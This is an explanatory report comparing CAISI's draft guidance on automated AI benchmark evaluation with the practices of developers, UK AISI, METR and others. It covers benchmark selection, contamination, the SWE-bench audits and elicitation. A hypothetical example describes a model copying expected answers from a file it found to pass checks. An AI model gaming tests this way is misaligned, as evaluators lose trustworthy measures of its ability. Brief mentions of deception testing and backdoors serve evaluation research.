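# How CAISI's guidance on AI evaluation compares with what other evaluators do

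## Who tests AI models, and what has CAISI advised them to do?

AI evaluation tests what AI models can do and how they behave. Businesses use the results to choose products, developers use them to decide whether a new model is fit for release, and governments want to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The field has few settled rules. Two teams can put the same questions to the same model and publish different scores because one allowed the model more attempts or better tools, and readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

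The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. On 30 January 2026 it published draft advice called NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST acknowledges in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The advice is voluntary, and the other organisations that test models have their own practices.

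### Who does the testing

The companies that build AI models do most of the testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test a model during training and again before release, mainly to help them decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. They report some of this work in a system card, a document published with the model (Google usually calls it a "model card"). Developers have more control over testing than any other evaluator because they hold the model, can test it with the safeguards switched off, and decide which outsiders may do the same. They also stand to lose money from a bad result.

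CAISI tests AI models for the US government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026, sets out its mandate. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without asking permission because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. But CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and nothing in its mandate lets it stop a release.

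CAISI develops some of its tests with partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI developed with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, and Scale withheld the questions so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Scale ran about 30 models on the set. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question was open to misuse.

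The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. It too relies on developers to give it access to models before release, and no statute lets it block a model because of its test results. Part of its influence comes from tools and methods that others adopt, such as Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and its written protocol for getting the best performance out of a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points evaluators to both. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States.

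Third-party evaluators are neither developers nor governments. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Wichita State University and others named both as auditors in a comment to NIST. They placed this style of testing, which is concerned with extreme or harmful capabilities, closest to the AI developers and furthest from the traditional engineering practice of testing and validating systems. A third party may work for a developer, a government or a firm choosing a product. Unless its client or the developer grants it more access, it can test only what is on sale or free to download.

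### CAISI's history

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a draft from that period, NIST AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found the statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to hold systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them.

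In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST gives no date or reason for the change on the centre's page. The likely cause is *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), he told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the stated reason, that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order defines SI exactly as existing statute defines AI.

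The centre's work has changed less than its name. Its present page lists, almost word for word, the tasks that SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, copied from the Commerce Department's announcement in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The name CAISI is still more familiar, and it appears on NIST AI 800-2 and most of the centre's other publications. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has the same initials, and the International Network, to which both countries belong, writes "U.S. CAISI" for the American centre.

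### One test, from question to score

A hypothetical test shows what these organisations do and where they make choices. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair faulty accounting software without human help. The ability to repair unfamiliar code is the *construct*, the thing the test should measure. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so the evaluator uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. This one has 200 small programs with one fault each, and a program counts as repaired if it passes a series of hidden checks. The score doesn't fully capture the construct, because real accounting systems are large and their faults interact. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still be of little use to an accountant.

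A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To let it work on a program, the evaluator adds a *scaffold* (or harness), software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes and repeats the cycle until the model finishes or runs out of budget. A model working this way is called an *agent*. The scaffold is one part of the *protocol*, which covers every setting and procedure of the test, including the wording of the instructions, the tools, the spending limit, the number of attempts, internet access and how the test is scored.

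On the first attempts, the model saves its repairs in the wrong folder and fails every check. This reveals something about the instructions but very little about the model's skill, so the evaluator rewords the task, allows longer reasoning and tries again. This is *elicitation*, the adjustment of prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model can do. CAISI calls it performance optimization in NIST AI 800-2. The risk is that an evaluator who keeps adjusting against the same items will end up with settings that work only for those items. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the benchmark into two to five items for a first look, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run. By these rules of thumb, 200 programs might be split into four, 146 and 50.

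In the final run the model repairs 34 of the 50 programs, or 68%. The evaluator then reads the *transcripts* (often called logs), which are the full records of what the model received, wrote and did. In four of the 34 successes, the model had come across a file with the expected answers and copied from it. This is *evaluation cheating*, which means scoring by a route the test's designers did not intend, whatever the reason. Counting those four as failures lowers the score to 30 out of 50, or 60%. CAISI has published separate research on evaluation cheating.

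As a description of these 50 programs, 60% is exact. The evaluator, though, wants to know about programs of this kind in general. Expected performance on the wider population of questions from which the items come is *generalized accuracy*, and 50 items give only an estimate of it. If they resemble a random draw from that population, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

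and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. A second model that scored 66% might be no better than this one. (CAISI and another NIST laboratory took up the statistics in a report of February 2026, NIST AI 800-3, which NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces.)

The evaluator then publishes the result, which a developer would put in its system card and other evaluators would put in a report. The evidence supports a claim that the model repaired 60% of 50 small faulty programs, with this scaffold and one attempt at each, but not a claim that it can maintain accounting software.

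### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

According to NIST, CAISI's draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems, though NIST hopes it will also help people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. The draft covers one type of test, the automated benchmark evaluation, in which software does the scoring, and includes tests of AI agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers this type best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and weaker where judgement is subjective or a human takes part.

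The advice sets out nine numbered practices in three stages, following the order of the imaginary test. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses nearly all of the practices by number.

The first stage is to define objectives and select benchmarks:

- Practice 1.1: evaluators should define what they want to measure and what they will use the measurement for.
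- Practice 1.2: they should select benchmarks that meet those objectives, and document whether each one measures the construct directly or only a proxy for it.

The next is to implement and run the evaluation:

- Practice 2.1: they should design the protocol around comparability between models, external validity (a resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimization.
- Practice 2.2: they should, in all likelihood, write the evaluation code, which is the step that the International Network puts at this point in a guide that otherwise keeps to CAISI's order.
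- Practice 2.3: they should run the evaluation and track its results.
- Practice 2.4: they should debug the evaluation, since a wrong answer key changes the score while the model stays the same.

The last is to analyse and report the results:

- Practice 3.1: they should analyse the results statistically and state the uncertainty, for instance as a standard error or a confidence interval.
- Practice 3.2: they should share the details and data of the evaluation, and consider giving results item by item as well as in total.
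- Practice 3.3: they should make qualified claims, which go no further than the benchmark's scope allows.

CAISI marks some of these points as emerging practices, which some evaluators have begun to follow but the field has not yet adopted. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* picks out two: measuring a model's worst-case behaviour as well as its average (under practice 1.1), and releasing transcripts (under 3.2). CAISI also asked the public which of its practices were emerging and which were existing best practices, so it was evidently unsure how to classify some of them. The label affects how much one can infer when an evaluator departs from the guidance. Publishing a score with no account of the protocol is a much more basic omission than not publishing transcripts, which is still a fairly new idea.

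Several comments to CAISI concern what the draft leaves out. The Princeton researchers object that it deals mainly with accuracy and too little with reliability. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally. An agent with a 70% success rate may fail at the same tasks every time or at different tasks on each run. Its owner can avoid giving it the tasks it fails at only if they stay the same, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. The researchers want CAISI to add reliability to the design principles in practice 2.1 and to require repeated runs (they use five per task). The draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

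NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups. The Alliance had applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers, looking for racial steering, and concluded that the decisions with the highest stakes fall in the first stage. An evaluation that doesn't set out to look for discrimination can be faultless from practice 2.1 onwards and still miss it. The groups want CAISI to add tests for discrimination to practice 1.1 wherever civil rights law applies. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the coverage of agents, including scaffolds, budgets and stopping conditions. The organisation, which promotes independent credentials for AI agents, complains that CAISI treats a test as a single event and doesn't advise when to repeat it after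 a model has changed, although insurers and certifiers may rely on the result for months.

Some of these objections ask for guidance outside the draft's scope. CAISI says in the draft that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. The Princeton objection is harder to leave to later guidelines, because running an automated benchmark repeatedly is still automated benchmarking, and CAISI could add repeated runs without widening the draft's scope.

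The comment period for NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. In July the International Network was still linking to the initial public draft, so CAISI had probably not issued a final version by then. Evaluators who follow the guidance have been using a text that CAISI may still revise.

### Voluntary guidance and de facto standards

CAISI's guidance is voluntary, so an evaluator who ignores all nine practices breaks no CAISI rule. NIST describes its aim as the "voluntary adoption" of good practices, and it does not inspect or fine evaluators. The guidance also differs from a formal standard, which a committee of interested parties agrees on and a standards body publishes. NIST is working towards a formal standard in a separate project. It has outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which is a starting text for a private-sector committee. Any resulting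 standard would also be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

A de facto standard is a norm that people follow in practice although no authority has imposed it. For example, no law requires the QWERTY keyboard layout, but a manufacturer who dropped it would lose most of its customers. NIST AI 800-2 would be a de facto standard if evaluators commonly did what CAISI recommends, if this practice could be traced to the guidance, and if departing from it put them at a disadvantage.

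Published reports can largely show whether a practice is common. Tracing it to CAISI is harder, because evaluators' existing practices shaped much of CAISI's guidance. NIST says that the practices in NIST AI 800-2 reflect CAISI's experience of working with leading US AI organisations. In December 2025, the month before the draft appeared, CAISI met industry representatives and members of the International Network in San Diego to identify best practices, and NIST reports that their preliminary consensus matched much of CAISI's ongoing work. If a system card agrees with NIST AI 800-2, CAISI may therefore only have written down what the developer was already doing. Better evidence of CAISI's influence would be a citation, a term that CAISI introduced, or a change in practice after January 2026 on a point where evaluators had differed.

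An evaluator that departs from a common practice could lose a contract, a developer could refuse to share a model with it, or other evaluators could decline to compare its scores with their own. If an evaluator can leave out its confidence intervals without any of these consequences, then reporting them is a custom, even if most evaluators do it.

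## Do evaluators choose their tests as the guidance asks?

A benchmark can suit one purpose and be useless for another, so CAISI puts the purpose (practice 1.1) before the choice of benchmark (practice 1.2) in NIST AI 800-2. UK AISI, METR, the developers and CAISI itself want their results for different reasons and choose very different tests.

### What practices 1.1 and 1.2 involve

The International Network built its guide on CAISI's draft and gives two examples of an evaluation's purpose: comparing the capabilities of several models, and assessing the risk that people will misuse one of them for cyberattacks. Comparing models requires a benchmark on which they get different scores. Assessing the risk of cyberattacks requires tasks that resemble an attack, and the results are useful even if every model fails.

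NIST notes that people often make claims about a broad capability, such as mathematical reasoning, when the benchmark only measured how accurately a model answers maths problems. The International Network advises evaluators to define the construct (what the test is meant to measure) before testing, to say what the definition leaves out, and to measure separate skills separately.

For practice 1.2, the Network's version comes down largely to four checks on each candidate benchmark:

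- Does it measure the construct directly, or is it a proxy? A proxy needs evidence that links it to the construct, for instance from experts or from a threat model (an account of who might do harm and how).
- Is the difficulty right? A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. A human score on the same items helps to show whether 10%, say, is a good result or a bad one.
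- Are the items sound? Evaluators should read some of them by hand, and there should be enough variety that one quirk doesn't sway the result.
- Could the model have seen the items in training? This is *contamination*, and it can raise a score without any gain in ability. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers also ask CAISI to have evaluators check whether a benchmark lets them repeat and reword each task, because an agent that handles a request well may fail when the same request is reworded.

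### Purpose-built tests at UK AISI and METR

UK AISI builds some of its own tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for an agent to attack. The attack has 32 steps, and the range tests whether an agent can carry out the whole sequence. Separate hacking puzzles would be a weak proxy for this, because an agent could be good at every puzzle and still lose track of a password it had stolen ten steps earlier. The length of the attack also keeps the test useful when agents can't finish it, because the evaluator can still distinguish an agent that stops at step 9 from one that stops at step 20.

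The range is still a proxy for a real attack. A company's network has staff who may notice an intruder, and no single simulation can represent every company. Thirty-two steps in one network also give much less variety than 32 unrelated tasks. If the simulated network contains a weakness that one model is especially good at exploiting, that model may get much further than it would elsewhere. The range gives UK AISI good evidence about long attacks, but other tests are needed to show how far the result generalises.

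METR writes its own tasks for a different purpose, which is to put every model on one scale. It finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The human baseline that the International Network recommends is therefore part of METR's measurement.

However, to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the estimate has a very wide interval and shows little more than that the true length is high. Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but they are expensive to prepare, since a skilled person has to spend a week on a week-long task before METR knows where it belongs on the scale. Evaluators who rely on public benchmarks can switch to a harder one when models saturate the old one, but METR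 has to build the harder tasks itself.

Practice 1.2 covers choosing benchmarks. For organisations that want to design their own assessments, NIST has drafted separate advice, NIST AI 200-2, which describes a four-stage method called the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST intends the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests and invited comments until 6 October 2026.

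### OpenAI and the SWE-bench audits

Developers choose benchmarks for more than one purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company reports results on a range of external and internal benchmarks with each model release to track progress from model to model. OpenAI also relies on accurate measurement for decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework (its rules for deciding when a model's capabilities call for stronger safeguards). A well-known public benchmark is useful for tracking progress because other developers report scores on it too. When results inform safety decisions, a flawed benchmark could lead OpenAI to misjudge how dangerous a model is.

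SWE-bench, which measures coding ability, became the best-known example of a flawed test. The model gets a description of a fault in a real software project and writes a repair, and automatic checks called unit tests decide whether the repair works. In the original set, some checks rejected correct repairs, some descriptions were too vague, and some checks could fail just because of the computer they ran on. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

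In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had checks that reject correct repairs. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. It stopped using the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

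A model that solved every other problem in SWE-bench Verified but failed the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to pass checks that reject correct repairs, either by happening to write its repair in the form they require or by reproducing the original repair from its training data. Above 84%, a better score is therefore only weak evidence of better programming. The threshold may be lower, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems, and some of those may also be flawed.

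Following Practice 1.2 would have exposed the risk of contamination at the start. The faults came from public projects whose repairs were also public, so anyone who asked in 2024 whether a model could have seen them in training would have had to answer yes, even without an audit.

The faulty checks are a harder case for the guidance, because OpenAI had already inspected the items as practice 1.2 recommends, with three experts per problem, and still missed about 82 bad problems. It found them by examining what a strong model kept failing, which is part of debugging (practice 2.4). This method only works once a model is good enough for its failures to look suspicious, so evaluators have to repeat it as models improve. The Box Commons' complaint that CAISI treats a test as a single event applies here, because a benchmark that passed inspection in 2024 needed another inspection by 2026.

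OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released. Pro was harder and broader, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the older benchmark had 500, all in Python. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit easily confused with CAISI, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that leading models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks.

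*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. A commenter reported auditing the whole set and finding that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some checks required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen, which a model could produce only by guessing or from memory. In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

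The flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified affect at least 16% of the full set, so its replacement, Pro, may well have been worse, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 16% is a minimum. Pro was difficult enough but failed the check on quality, and OpenAI took about five months to find this out. An evaluator rushing to replace a saturated benchmark can easily make the same mistake, because low first scores show that the new benchmark is difficult without revealing broken items, which make it look even harder.

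### CAISI's turn to unseen data

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale released in October 2026 under its agreement with CAISI, avoids the contamination problem because its questions are private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on the test rather than at what it measures.

CAISI and Scale wanted to know how much a language model helps a novice with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Existing benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. Scale instead wrote ambiguous questions. A user might ask how to synthesise a protein when the same process could yield either a useful material or a harmful one.

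DualChem does fairly well on the checks in practice 1.2. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The best model scored about 67%, so the benchmark is far from saturated. It is weaker as a measure of how much a model helps a novice, because a novice with a correct answer still has to understand it, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. FedScoop also gives no score for human chemists, or for novices with a search engine, so it is hard to say whether 67% is worrying.

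Scale also examined how models judge risk, a separate construct from chemical knowledge. Its researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. "[W]e actually don't see this dependency," said Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts', and a single accuracy score would have shown neither result.

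OpenAI made the opposite choice about data in MedChemBench, its test of medicinal chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, the test's 99 problems come from 117 published papers and patents. Published research supplies real measurements for grading answers, but Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar como* (2026) reports that OpenAI cannot rule out that its models had already been exposed to the sources.

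MedChemBench looks less saturated when GPT-6 Astra's score is broken down by skill. The model earned 83.3% of the available credit overall and 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties. OpenAI followed good practice by reporting the skills separately and by saying that the results don't establish whether a model can discover a drug.

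Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, also tests models on unseen data, in areas beyond national security. It runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme separate from CAISI's guidance. Under a road map dated 24 July (NIST, 2026), an organisation submits a private dataset and a task, developers submit their models, and NIST runs the models on data that none of them has trained on. NIST then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty. A hospital, for example, could learn how leading models handle its scans without publishing the scans or running the evaluation itself.

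AITE is still small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST presents the programme mainly as a way to measure performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes its focus as model safety. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. Testing on unseen data removes one source of error, but the evaluator still has to show that the test resembles the intended use.

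### The civil rights objection

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and its co-signatories, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), ask for changes that would make evaluators look for discrimination. Under their version of practice 1.1, evaluators of systems for high-stakes fields such as housing or lending would test for disparate treatment (different outputs for identical inputs, depending on a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for a protected group). Under their practice 1.2, evaluators would also record whether the chosen benchmark can detect such differences. The groups say that current benchmarks were not designed to detect them.

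Discrimination is within the draft's scope, though outside its main focus. The introduction, in a passage the Princeton researchers quote, says that the draft focuses on measuring capabilities, "although many practices also apply to evaluating other behavioral properties". A model's tendency to steer Black and white buyers towards different neighbourhoods is such a property. CAISI already mentions worst-case behaviour under practice 1.1, and could name discriminatory output as an example there without changing the document's structure. CAISI's interests also go beyond capability, since part of the DualChem project concerns whether models answer questions they should refuse.

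Other requests in the letter don't fit CAISI's guidance, which is voluntary and so cannot make an assessment mandatory. Human review and field testing may well be necessary (the Alliance's staff read raw data and found errors that automated scoring had missed), but they fall outside guidance on automated benchmarks. The groups also want monitoring after deployment, which NIST (2026) addressed in a separate report, NIST AI 800-4, the same month as the letter. Finally, they worry that a model may do well because existing benchmarks test too few patterns of discrimination. They treat this as contamination, but it is a gap in coverage, which evaluators would address by defining the construct better rather than by keeping the questions secret.

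Evaluators who haven't thought of testing for discrimination will find little in the draft's practice 1.1 to remind them, though the draft doesn't prevent such testing, and the Alliance did it while applying the draft. The International Network's guide is not much better on this point. Its example of how a business purpose shapes a test is a hiring tool, and the choice it discusses is between missing strong candidates and letting through unqualified ones.

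Politics may make CAISI reluctant to add the reminder. In a March update for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) lists the tasks it has been given, which include removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. That instruction concerns a different document, and discrimination law is not the same as a diversity programme. Even so, CAISI would be adding language about protected groups to one NIST publication while NIST was removing related language from another.

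### Public tests and private tests

Saturation and contamination are problems for all four kinds of evaluator, and they can affect even tests built around a specific threat. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. This suggests that evaluators could respond to saturation by keeping the tasks that still separate models and retiring the rest, which would take less work than replacing the whole benchmark.

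The evaluators differ more over whether to share their tests. Public benchmarks suit a developer that wants to show progress, because readers can compare its scores with those of its rivals. The International Network also sees earlier results as a reason to choose a benchmark, since they help an evaluator notice when something has gone wrong. Evaluators who work on national security have good reason to keep their tests private. If Scale published DualChem, developers could train on the questions, deliberately or not, and later scores would show less about the danger. METR combines elements of both approaches by writing its own tasks but reporting every model on the same scale. These choices are all consistent with practice 1.1, because they follow from the evaluators' different purposes.

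If some of the answers in a private benchmark are wrong, only the people who hold the questions can find out. The SWE-bench audits show why this matters. A commenter on a forum could audit Scale's SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, but outsiders cannot audit Scale's DualChem in the same way. Expert review is some reassurance, but the audits also show its limits, since SWE-bench Verified had three expert reviewers for every problem. AITE offers comparable scores on private data, which improves on a private test that only one organisation runs, but outsiders still cannot audit the questions.

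## How hard do evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance?

After choosing a benchmark, an evaluator has to decide how much help to give the model. Longer reasoning, better tools and clearer instructions can all raise a score. Evaluators who want to rank several models usually give each of them the same help, while those who want to know what a capable criminal could do with a model look for the settings that suit that model best.

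### The conflict between comparability and elicitation

CAISI names both comparability and performance optimization (its term for elicitation) in NIST AI 800-2, practice 2.1, but an evaluator often can't fully achieve both. Suppose model A does best with long instructions and model B with short ones. If both get the long instructions, A may score higher because those instructions suit it. If the evaluator tunes the instructions for each model, each score comes closer to what the model can do, but A may score higher because the evaluator spent more time on it.

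The International Network eases the conflict by treating how answers are graded separately from how they are produced. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers with the same criteria and the same graders. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends largely on the purpose of the test, which they wrote down as their objective under practice 1.1. A company that will use one fixed prompt for whichever model it buys should test every model with that prompt. A government that fears a cyberattack should not limit its tests to one fixed prompt, because an attacker will keep rewriting the prompt until it works.

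Cost control, another of CAISI's principles in practice 2.1, limits how much evaluators can do to bring out a model's best performance. Trying ten prompts costs about ten times as much as trying one, and longer reasoning raises the cost of every item. The Network leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice, a question that matters most to small third-party evaluators.

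NIST lists how sensitive benchmark results are to prompts and task design among its open research questions. The evidence so far suggests that they are very sensitive. According to UK AISI, earlier joint tests by national institutes showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, cites a 2024 METR finding that differences in elicitation changed performance on some agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. A capability result reported without its test settings therefore shows only how the model performed in one unspecified configuration.

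### UK AISI's elicitation protocol

UK AISI is chiefly worried about underestimating dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its own researchers, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The International Network's guide draws on the same checklist and supplies the numbers. Together they give roughly this procedure:

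1. Establish a baseline, so that it is clear later what the elicitation added, and decide how to analyse the results.
2. Run a pilot on two to five exploratory items. Researchers read the outputs by hand and fix egregious failures, such as answers in a format that the scoring software can't read.
3. Tune on 70 to 80% of the items. Researchers can vary the prompts, add tools such as a command line, improve the scaffold, or have the model produce several answers and pick the best. They record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
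4. Freeze the settings and run the untouched 20 to 30%.
5. Report the attempts that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

UK AISI also varies elicitation to represent different attackers. An amateur may only be able to write prompts, while a well-funded group can get more out of the model by building a scaffold in which many copies of it criticise each other's work.

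A worked example shows why the tuning items and the test items must be separate. Take a benchmark of 100 items and split it into 4 for exploration, 70 for tuning and 26 for the final test. The researchers try ten prompts on the 70 tuning items. Unknown to them, the prompts make no difference, and the model's true success rate is 60% with every one. Each score still varies by chance, with a standard error of about 5.9 points. The researchers pick the prompt with the highest score. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores lies on average about 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the winning prompt will show about

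$$60 + 1.54 \times 5.9 \approx 69\%.$$

The researchers appear to have gained 9 points by prompting, but the whole gain is luck. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because all ten prompts are tested on the same 70 items and an easy set would raise every score. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, the top prompt would score about 66%, which is still too high.

Running the winning prompt on the 26 untouched items removes the bias, so the expected score is 60% again. But with 26 items the 95% interval is about plus or minus 19 points, and there is more than a one in three chance that the clean score differs from the true score by over 9 points. Any one clean result may therefore be no closer to the true score than the biased one, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging clean scores over many benchmarks removes most of the noise, whereas the upward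 bias from tuning on the reported items remains in the average.

The Network says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentages. With several thousand items, an evaluator can tune on a small fraction and keep the rest for the test. With only 100, swapping the two sets (26 for tuning and 70 for the test) would narrow the interval to about 11 points either way, but the researchers would have much less evidence for choosing their prompt.

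### METR's rules for failures

METR (2024) also separates tuning from testing in its elicitation guidelines, and gives more detailed advice on what to do when a model fails. Evaluators first work through a development set (METR's name for the tuning items), find the most important causes of failure, and deal with them by improving the scaffold or even by training the model further. METR then distinguishes failures by their cause:

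- *Spurious* failures come from the test set-up rather than from the model's ability. Evaluators may correct these even in the final test, by repairing the fault and running the task again, by patching the individual failure, or by counting the run as a success.
- *Real* bottlenecks are limits of the model itself. Evaluators should make a good-faith effort to overcome them on the development set, and must leave alone any that remain in the final test.
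- *Tradeoffs* lie between the two. Evaluators may treat them as spurious, or fix at least the five most important types during development and count whatever is left as real.

In the accounting example from the first section, saving a repair in the wrong folder would be a spurious failure, and misunderstanding the fault would be a real one. The rules let METR avoid blaming a model for a broken tool, but they leave much to the evaluator's judgement. Counting a failed run as a success assumes that the model would have finished the task without the spurious problem. This is sensible for an evaluator who mainly fears underestimating a danger. But a developer who wanted a high score could make the same assumption too often, so readers need to know how many runs the evaluator corrected.

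### Larger token budgets

Models read and write text in short chunks called tokens. To keep tests affordable, most evaluators cap how many tokens an agent may use on a task. The cap did little harm while models got stuck early, because extra tokens rarely led to a solution.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed by November 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with much larger limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Improvement from using more computing power during a test is called *inference scaling*.

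UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain of 25 points takes about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The cost is still modest for a government. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, or $35,500 with ten different prompts.

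Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is so small that few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to how cheaply an attacker could operate, but a poor one to the most a model can do, because a hostile state may be willing to pay far more.

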